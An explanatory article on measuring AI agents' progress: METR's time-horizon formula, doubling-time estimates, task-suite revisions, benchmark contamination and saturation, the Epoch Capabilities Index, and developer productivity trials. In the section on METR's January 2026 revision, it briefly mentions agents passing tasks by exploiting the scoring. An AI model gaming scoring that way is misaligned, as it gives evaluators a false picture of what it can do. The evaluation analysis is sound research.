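|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | $0.17 | $0.51 | $30.27 |
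| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | $0.35 | $0.64 | $19.03 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | $1.42 | $2.46 | $19.76 |

GPT OSS 120B is the cheapest of the three models, but it becomes the most expensive once the cost of human review is included. Including that cost also nearly eliminates the price difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

A developer at the same hourly rate could finish a 15-minute fix for $15, less than any of the three agents would cost. For a two-hour fix costing $120, even GPT OSS 120B would be cheaper if its pass rate and the review time stayed the same, though longer jobs tend to have lower pass rates and take longer to review. Good automated tests would help by rejecting some failures before a developer sees them. But maintainers reject many changes that pass, so the cost per accepted change is probably higher than the table shows.

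## How human times and agent runs become a time horizon

An agent might pass nearly every task that takes a person five minutes, about half of those that take an hour, and almost none that take a week. METR fits a curve to results like these, showing how the chance of success changes with human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

### The formula and a worked example

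Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of passing a task as

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten minutes counts the same as going from five hours to ten hours.

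Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6 for each doubling of t. A four-hour task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

The same formula gives the 80% horizon. Because σ(1.39) is 80%, the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/β) = 60 / 2^2.3 ≈ 12 minutes

The rest of this agent's curve looks like this:

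| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails about one in seven tasks that take a person under eight minutes, and it completes about one in seven that take a full working day.

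### Fitting the curve

METR runs each agent six to eight times on every task and marks each run as a pass or a failure. It then chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled,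 to over two hours. The drop in the 50% horizon was large only for this model, whose horizon was closest to the length of METR's longest tasks.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same h and β, so it is also not a separate measurement. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* notes that this was below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon was under three hours. These figures imply that the two models' curves crossed at about 50 minutes, with Codex-Max ahead on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 ahead on longer ones. On METR's newer task suite, the two models' 80% horizons were almost equal, so the difference on short tasks may have been noise.

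Other statistical choices matter more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% one. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Nobody can measure horizons at much higher success rates with the current tasks. The example curve would give a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, because even a perfect agent could not reach 99% if 2% of them were broken.

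### The horizons of the 2024 and 2025 models

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong agent passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the long end of the suite, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer task length. The mistake therefore made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' horizons too short. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

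The table gives METR's estimates on its January 2026 task suite. The intervals and 80% horizons predate the correction. The last column has corrected figures from METR's leaderboard, as listed in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes | Corrected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 (3–10) | 1 | |
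| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 | 1 | |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 19 | 3 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 20 | 2 | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 38 | 6 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 (32–106) | 10 | |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 (74–201) | 24 | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 (117–480) | 32 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 237 | 41 | 224 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 (170–729) | 42 | 293 |
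| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 394 | 55 | 352 |

The 50% horizon grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It doubled six times in 18 months, or once every three months. The 80% horizon doubled about five and a half times over the same period, so the growth did not come only from occasional successes on long tasks.

The rise is a little slower after the correction. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* also lists a version of GPT-4o at 7 minutes. This is probably a corrected figure, because the mistake had made weak models look worse than they were. Going from 7 minutes to 293 takes 5.4 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

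### How uncertain each horizon is

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It then refits the curve, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows roughly how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked different tasks of the same kind.

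The range is wide partly because few tasks have lengths near the horizons of the best models. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models mostly fell. The post also argues that a company could raise its score, even by accident, by training on those tasks' topics, which are public. METR found that leaving out every task whose text or solution is public usually changes a 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, which is some evidence against a large effect from published tasks. But this check can't detect training on similar tasks.

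*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's time-horizon estimates can't separate models that clearly differ in ability. For example, the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the newer model was plainly better.

Comparisons between models' time horizons are more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, because every model attempts the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, all the horizons come out too long, but the ratio between any two changes much less. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the growth rate than in any single horizon. Small differences are still uncertain, and METR advises against drawing conclusions from whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

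### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the growth rate, Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. The fit uses every model, not just the first and last. For leading models released from 2019 to early 2025, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

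Recent growth was faster. In its January 2026 release, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024, though the new tasks account for part of the difference from earlier estimates. These figures are based on few models. The original study had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and the January release had 11 altogether.

In a rough version of the same calculation, the doubling time depends on which models are included. A line through all 11 models in the table above gives 3.3 months, compared with 2.7 months for the five models from 2024 and 4.3 months for the six from 2025. This difference doesn't show that progress slowed down, because one unusually good or bad model can shift a line through five or six points, and the release dates are bunched at the end of 2025.

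The data points are also too few to show what kind of curve the horizons follow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's original data with a curve that levels off, and concludes that a plateau is plausible. METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and notes that when only the rising part of a levelling-off curve is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so horizons had not levelled off by then.

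### Horizons from SWE-bench Verified

The formula works on any benchmark that has a human time for each task, and Kwa and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified using scores that companies had reported. The horizons again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but with a much shorter doubling time, which they attribute to time labels that underestimate how long the easiest issues take.

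The labels would need a large error to explain the whole gap. Over a year, the benchmark's 70-day doubling time gives 5.2 doublings, while the 143-day doubling time from METR's own tasks gives 2.6. To account for that difference, the labels for easy issues would have to be about six times too short if the labels for hard issues are right.

An error of that size is possible, given how much slower contractors were than maintainers on issues from METR's own repository. But the SWE-bench labels aren't based on a maintainer's knowledge of the code, so the true error is probably smaller. Contamination and better scaffolds may account for some of the remaining difference, because the scores came from the companies' own test setups.

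The benchmark is even less useful for measuring horizons in 2025. Few of its issues would take a developer more than an hour. Once an agent passes most of those, its 50% horizon lies beyond nearly all the tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### What a horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon refers to five hours of human working time, although people often take it to mean that an agent can work on its own for five hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a piece of code in one go. An agent may also run for many hours without having a long horizon, if it keeps failing.

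METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on each other, as when each fix to a complicated system reveals a new problem.

A horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job an agent can take over. The agent in the worked example passes 65% of half-hour tasks, but it could not take over 65% of a job made up of such tasks. Someone would have to find the failures, and some work is worth handing over only if it almost always succeeds. METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for some tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work an agent can take over either, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated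 ways that take longer to fix.

The figures also apply mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread what was on the screen.

### Why GPT-5 always passes some tasks and never passes others

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be very different. GPT-5 either always or never passes about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its original suite. If each of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

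Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ enormously in difficulty for an AI model. A person might spend two hours learning an unfamiliar file format that the model already knows. Another two-hour task might depend on noticing something that the model overlooks on every attempt. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds as often as it fails across all such tasks.

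The five RE-Bench tasks in METR's current suite are all rated at eight hours, but Claude Opus 4.5's success rate varied widely among them. It always passed one, passed half its attempts at repairing a damaged language model, and passed a quarter of its attempts at two others. It never passed the fifth, which involves turning a small model into a useful chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed that task every time. Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to about seven when the public tasks, which include all five of these, are excluded. METR attributes the drop mainly to the model's strong results on these five tasks.

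Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the whole dataset. If runs of the same task were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the human time, all the runs would have the same outcome for about 60% of model-task pairs. They did for 83%. Extra runs of the same task therefore add less information than METR's formula assumes, and new tasks would do more to narrow the intervals. The pattern also means that users will often waste effort by rerunning an agent on a job it has failed several times.

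### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. But Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians from the University of California, Berkeley, found in a reanalysis published in October 2026 that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method estimates each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI models passed it, and fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Outside the flat stretch, the curve is close to a straight line.

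Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by one point with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a point in total. An agent that passes half of all two-minute tasks then needs to improve by only half a point to reach a 30-minute horizon, which is almost four doublings. Another half point would take it only from 30 minutes to 42, and going from 30 minutes to five hours would take 3.3 points.

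The flexible curve also makes better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian compared it with a version of METR's formula in which all models share one β, using groups of tasks left out of the fitting. METR had found that this version predicted unseen results best. The flexible curve did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was concentrated in models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

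### What this does to the trend

On METR's scale, the best models' time horizon doubled about three times between May and December 2024, from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 38 minutes for o1. It doubled about three more times by November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. The flat stretch covers nearly all of the first rise and none of the second. Taken literally, this means the 2024 doublings were a smaller advance than the 2025 ones. An agent whose true 50% point moved from 5 minutes to 30 would be only slightly more likely to pass a task of any given length.

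But METR's horizons are not quite the task lengths at which models succeed 50% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method did. This is probably because METR's formula fits one simple curve to tasks of every length, so a model's h depends on more than its results near the 50% point. The flat stretch is too short a part of the range to distort that curve much.

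It is therefore still reasonable to treat METR's doublings as roughly equal steps in ability, in both 2024 and 2025. But the conversion to minutes fails for the weaker models. GPT-4o's time horizon of five minutes does not mean that it passed half of the five-minute tasks and clearly fewer of the 20-minute ones. The minutes are more meaningful for the best models of 2025, although the intervals are wide and the human times for long tasks are doubtful.

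The gain can also be expressed as a change in the odds of success instead of in minutes. If β is 0.6 for every model, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of passing any given task by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Six doublings multiply them by about 37, which would raise a 5% chance of success to 66%. This is only a rough guide because β varies between models, but it describes a large improvement whether or not a 30-minute task is harder than a three-minute one.

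The exponential trend also holds. Neither METR's formula nor the Berkeley method uses release dates to estimate a model's ability, so the steady rise over time comes from the results themselves, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. They are more cautious about longer tasks. METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and beyond that length difficulty might level off again or rise much more steeply. Another doubling of the horizon could therefore require much less improvement than the last one, or much more.

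## Telling better agents from a changed set of tasks

A pass rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. An agent that solves 80% of a suite's easy tasks and 20% of its hard ones scores 50% if the suite is evenly split and 68% if four fifths of the tasks are easy. If the agent improves to 90% and 40% but four fifths of the tasks are now hard, it still scores 50%.

| Mix of tasks | Old agent | Improved agent | Gain |
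|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths easy | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| Half easy, half hard | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Four fifths hard | 32% | 50% | 18 points |

Only figures in the same row give a fair comparison. If the old agent is tested on the easiest suite and the improved agent on the hardest, the score falls from 68% to 50%. The gain also differs from row to row, so the overall improvement depends on which mix of tasks matters.

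### METR's January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, and changed the instructions, scoring or human completion times of another 53. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 102 are unchanged. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original study. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that agents could pass by exploiting the scoring.

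The revision made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth per year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

The new figures mostly lie within METR's old confidence intervals, but those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR points out that the two suites share many tasks. METR says the figures changed because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, as it had no strict rule for what belongs in the suite.

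### Changing one thing at a time

METR also switched to different evaluation software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran some models in both programs on the same tasks. The resulting horizons, in minutes, make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
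|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | 320 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the horizon doubled 3.4 times on the old tasks in the old software. Changing only the software raises this to 3.7 doublings, changing only the tasks raises it to 4.3, and changing both raises it to 4.6. Changing the tasks therefore adds about 0.9 doublings and changing the software adds about 0.3, whichever change comes first.

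This split is rough because METR rounded the horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes, which matters for GPT-4o, and because some of the differences are due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when only the software changed, although GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in the old software.

METR's two trends also cover different models, because METR reran only 14 of 33, leaving out some that companies had withdrawn and others that were far from the best when they came out. This does not explain the shorter doubling time on the new suite. A line through nine leading models with horizons on both suites, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of about 129 days on the old suite and 100 on the new one, a slightly larger drop than METR reported. On the old suite, the doubling time for these nine models is 20 days longer than METR's figure,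 presumably because METR's trend covers different models, so the choice of models can evidently change the result as much as revising the tasks did.

Most of the growth remains when the tasks and software are held fixed. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times on the old tasks in the old software, 5.5 times on the old tasks in the new software, and 6.0 times after both changes. The two changes together account for about one of the six doublings. Without them, the horizon still grew 31-fold in 18 months.

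Nearly all the extra growth comes from lower estimates for the weaker models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon grew 5.2-fold on the old suite and 5.3-fold on the new one. The revision therefore raised the measured growth for 2024 but barely changed it for 2025.

On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, which means tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* presented roughly that rate as news, compared with threefold before 2024. The post contrasts the revised estimate with a seven-month doubling time, but that figure covers the whole period since 2019. For that period, METR gets the same 196 days on both suites when it reuses its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

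### Picking problems that models fail

Some researchers keep only the problems that the best current models get wrong, which can also make scores rise even if agents haven't improved. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Researchers run it once and keep the 50 problems it failed, so its score on the finished benchmark is zero. If they ran the same agent again, it would solve about 25 of the 50. A new model that is no better would also score about 50%, which would look like a large improvement over zero.

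The effect is smaller when agents fail the same tasks every time, as they often do. But a new model with different strengths still has an advantage over the model used to filter the tasks. Kwa and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as a benchmark built this way. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best score on the exam rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. The filtering may account for part of that rise.

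METR's suite has some protection against this. Its staff wrote the very short questions before running any models on them, and they did not design HCAST to be as hard as possible for AI. But METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Such a suite contains few tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade, so scores on it should rise faster than scores on all the work that models couldn't do at the start. METR had chosen its original tasks by March 2025, so the models of 2025 are most likely to benefit.

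METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* notes that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If so, any survey of benchmarks would miss the fields where progress is slow.

### Tasks that a program can score

Automatic scoring lets METR run thousands of attempts, but it excludes work whose quality depends on judgement. It also favours the kind of checkable task that companies use for reinforcement learning. An agent may improve faster on such tasks than on the rest of an engineer's work, even if its developer never trained it on the benchmark.

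METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks for this reason, but doesn't know whether the gap is constant. If agents' horizons on judgement-heavy work are always a tenth of their horizons on METR's tasks, the doubling time is the same for both. If horizons on judgement-heavy work take twice as long to double, six doublings on METR's tasks would mean only three on that work, an eightfold gain instead of a 64-fold one. Both cases would produce the same results on automatically scored tasks.

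METR has begun to test other kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results from a set of tasks that includes longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even the models of 2026 were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR would need results for older models on the same tasks to find out how fast models' judgement is improving.

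### When models run out of hard tasks

A suite also stops distinguishing between models when they pass nearly everything in it. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are hardly possible without cheating. The small gain between those two models reflects how little room the test had left and gives almost no indication of how much they differ.

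On METR's suite, the horizon can still rise when hard tasks run out, but it then depends on very few tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours before correcting its calculation. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move that estimate to eight or 20 hours. Lee therefore doubts whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

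This is mainly a problem for the 2026 models. The January revision raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

Longer tasks would help, but Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. When the hard tasks run out, researchers therefore have to choose between keeping a suite that no longer distinguishes the best models and switching to a new one that may not be comparable with the old one.

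### Messier tasks

Real work is usually less tidy than a benchmark. To see whether this affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task "messy". For example, the agent may be able to make a mistake it can't undo, the environment may change while it works, it may have no way to check its answer, or the instructions may leave out some of the criteria for success. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

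The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional feature that made a task messy was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, so a task with eight such features would have a success rate almost 40 points below that of an average task of the same length. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks.

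This is fairly good evidence that a clean suite overstates agents' ability more than their rate of improvement. But the messier tasks are messy only by this suite's standards, and none of them involve other people, as most engineering projects do. The researchers also chose the features partly because they seemed to cause problems for the models of the time, so the 8-point effect may be too large for models released much earlier or later.

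Messiness can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues modified a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. The change made the task harder by METR's measure but easier for o1, so adding many tasks like it would lengthen o1's horizon.

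### Running old models again, or keeping the tasks fixed

The most direct way to remove the effect of new tasks is to run the old models on them too, in the same software as the new models. METR did this in its revision, so its new trend since 2023 does not mix scores from two task suites.

Rerunning old models on new tasks is possible only while those models are still available. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but only in the old software. An old model that is still available may perform poorly in current software, as the drop in GPT-4o's horizon suggests. Rerunning also can't show whether researchers picked the new tasks in a way that favours recent models, or whether those models benefit from contamination.

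The alternative is to keep a fixed set of tasks and report results on it separately. The 102 tasks that METR left unchanged could serve as this set. If scores on those tasks rise when agents run in the same software, a different mix of tasks can't be the reason. But as a fixed set gets older, contamination becomes more likely, faulty tasks stay in, and the best models eventually pass every task they can.

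A fixed set of tasks also measures improvement only on those tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' figures, the time horizon grew 4.6-fold on METR's tasks between the November 2023 GPT-4 and o1, but 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, even though neither set of tasks changed. Much of the difference probably comes from SWE-bench's short time labels for easy issues. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four issues labelled as taking under 15 minutes.

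Using many independent sets of tasks reduces the risk of being misled by an unusual one. METR calculated horizons for nine existing benchmarks and found that the horizons for software, competitive programming, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. The doubling time of roughly four months on its own tasks was therefore not unusual. But benchmarks tend to share a bias towards work that is easy to score, so their agreement doesn't rule out slower progress on other work.

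### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Few benchmarks last long enough to follow models over many years. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says they tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken several of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, which are related by

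expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model gets a higher C for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a higher D if capable models do badly on it. All the values therefore have to be estimated together.

A small example shows how the linking works. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark A and a newer one scores 90%. The newer model scores only 10% on a harder benchmark, B, where the newest model scores 50%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the difference in capability between two models is the difference in their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on a benchmark they share:

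- On benchmark A, the log-odds rise from 0 to 2.2, so the newer model is 2.2 above the old one.
- On benchmark B, they rise from −2.2 to 0, so the newest model is 2.2 above the newer one.
- The newest model is therefore 4.4 above the old one, although the two never took the same benchmark.

The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 1% on benchmark B. Anyone who still has access to the model could test this.

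The link depends on accurate scores for the model in the middle. Suppose that model scored 90% on A because it had seen some of the answers in training, and would otherwise have scored 75%. The first step should then be 1.1 instead of 2.2, and the total 3.3 instead of 4.4. Contamination in the middle model would account for a quarter of the measured progress. Such errors matter less when the benchmarks share many models. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect these to the public benchmarks, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

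Different test set-ups can also distort a link between benchmarks. If a company reports one benchmark with its best scaffold and an outside group runs the next with a plain one, the scaffolds' effect on scores may show up in the index as a property of the benchmark. Epoch AI calls its method an early attempt and wants better ways to ensure that scores are comparable.

A single number for each model is also adequate only if models differ mainly in one general ability. This is partly true on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between the success rates of different models across tasks, but it fell to 0.38 after they adjusted for each task's length and each model's overall ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that one axis is not enough, especially for comparing AI with people, and estimates four separate skills. The ECI is also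 hard to apply to coding agents because it covers much more than coding, so a model could rise on it by getting better at mathematics.

The index also can't show how large the gain between 2024 and 2025 was in practical terms. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150, so the 20-point gap is a matter of definition, like the 100 degrees Celsius between water's freezing and boiling points. The index is more useful for seeing whether progress between other models is speeding up or slowing down, which is one purpose of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it. To give an index value practical meaning, Epoch AI converts it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

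### Weighting tasks by the work people do

None of these methods determines which mix of tasks is right. METR's revision led it to stress the importance of defining this mix, and Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon only relative to a stated distribution of tasks.

An engineering team could supply such a definition from its own records by sorting a few months of work into types, measuring an agent's pass rate on each type, and weighting each rate by that type's share of the work. If 70% of the team's tasks resemble the easy ones in the opening example and 30% resemble the hard ones, the old agent scores 62% and the improved agent scores 75%. Adding more hard tasks to the suite would make the pass rate for hard tasks more precise but would not change its weight.

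The method fails for work that nobody has measured. Suppose the same team finds that these tasks are only 70% of its work, and no test covers the other 30%. The 13-point gain then adds 9 points to the total, and the rest of the change depends on unmeasured progress in the other 30%. The sample of tasks within each type also has to be representative. Kwa and colleagues reweighted their suite to several mixes of task length and got largely the same results, but reweighting can't correct for kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

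Data from inside AI companies suggests that measured horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with horizons extrapolated from the ECI to METR's scale. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may be error in the extrapolation, which goes well beyond the longest tasks that METR can measure reliably.

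A constant gap of that size would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. That period is short and does not directly measure 2024 or 2025, but the slower growth is a reason not to assume that real work follows the benchmark trend. The weights may also be wrong if they come from studies in which developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

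## Developers' speed with AI, and the tasks they choose to do with it

Unlike agents in benchmarks, developers largely choose their own tasks, and AI can change which ones they choose. METR has run two trials comparing how long developers take on their own tasks with and without AI. AI made them slower in early 2025 and seems to have made them a little faster later that year. By then, however, many developers refused to do some of their work without AI, so the second trial probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most.

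### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

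Each developer listed real bugs, features and other jobs, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it, so developers could not pick tasks to suit the result. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

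On the tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, usually running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the agent on 55% of these tasks and the chat on 48%, so the trial tested both agents and older kinds of help.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the formula

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

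T is the time the developer spent on the task, including changes after review. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and including it adjusts for the task's difficulty. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the difference would have been 34%, because slightly harder tasks happened to be randomly assigned to the AI group.

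Nobody had expected this. Here are the forecasts and the result for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 min |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast | 76 min |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 min |
| Measured | 119 min |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, even after weeks of using it.

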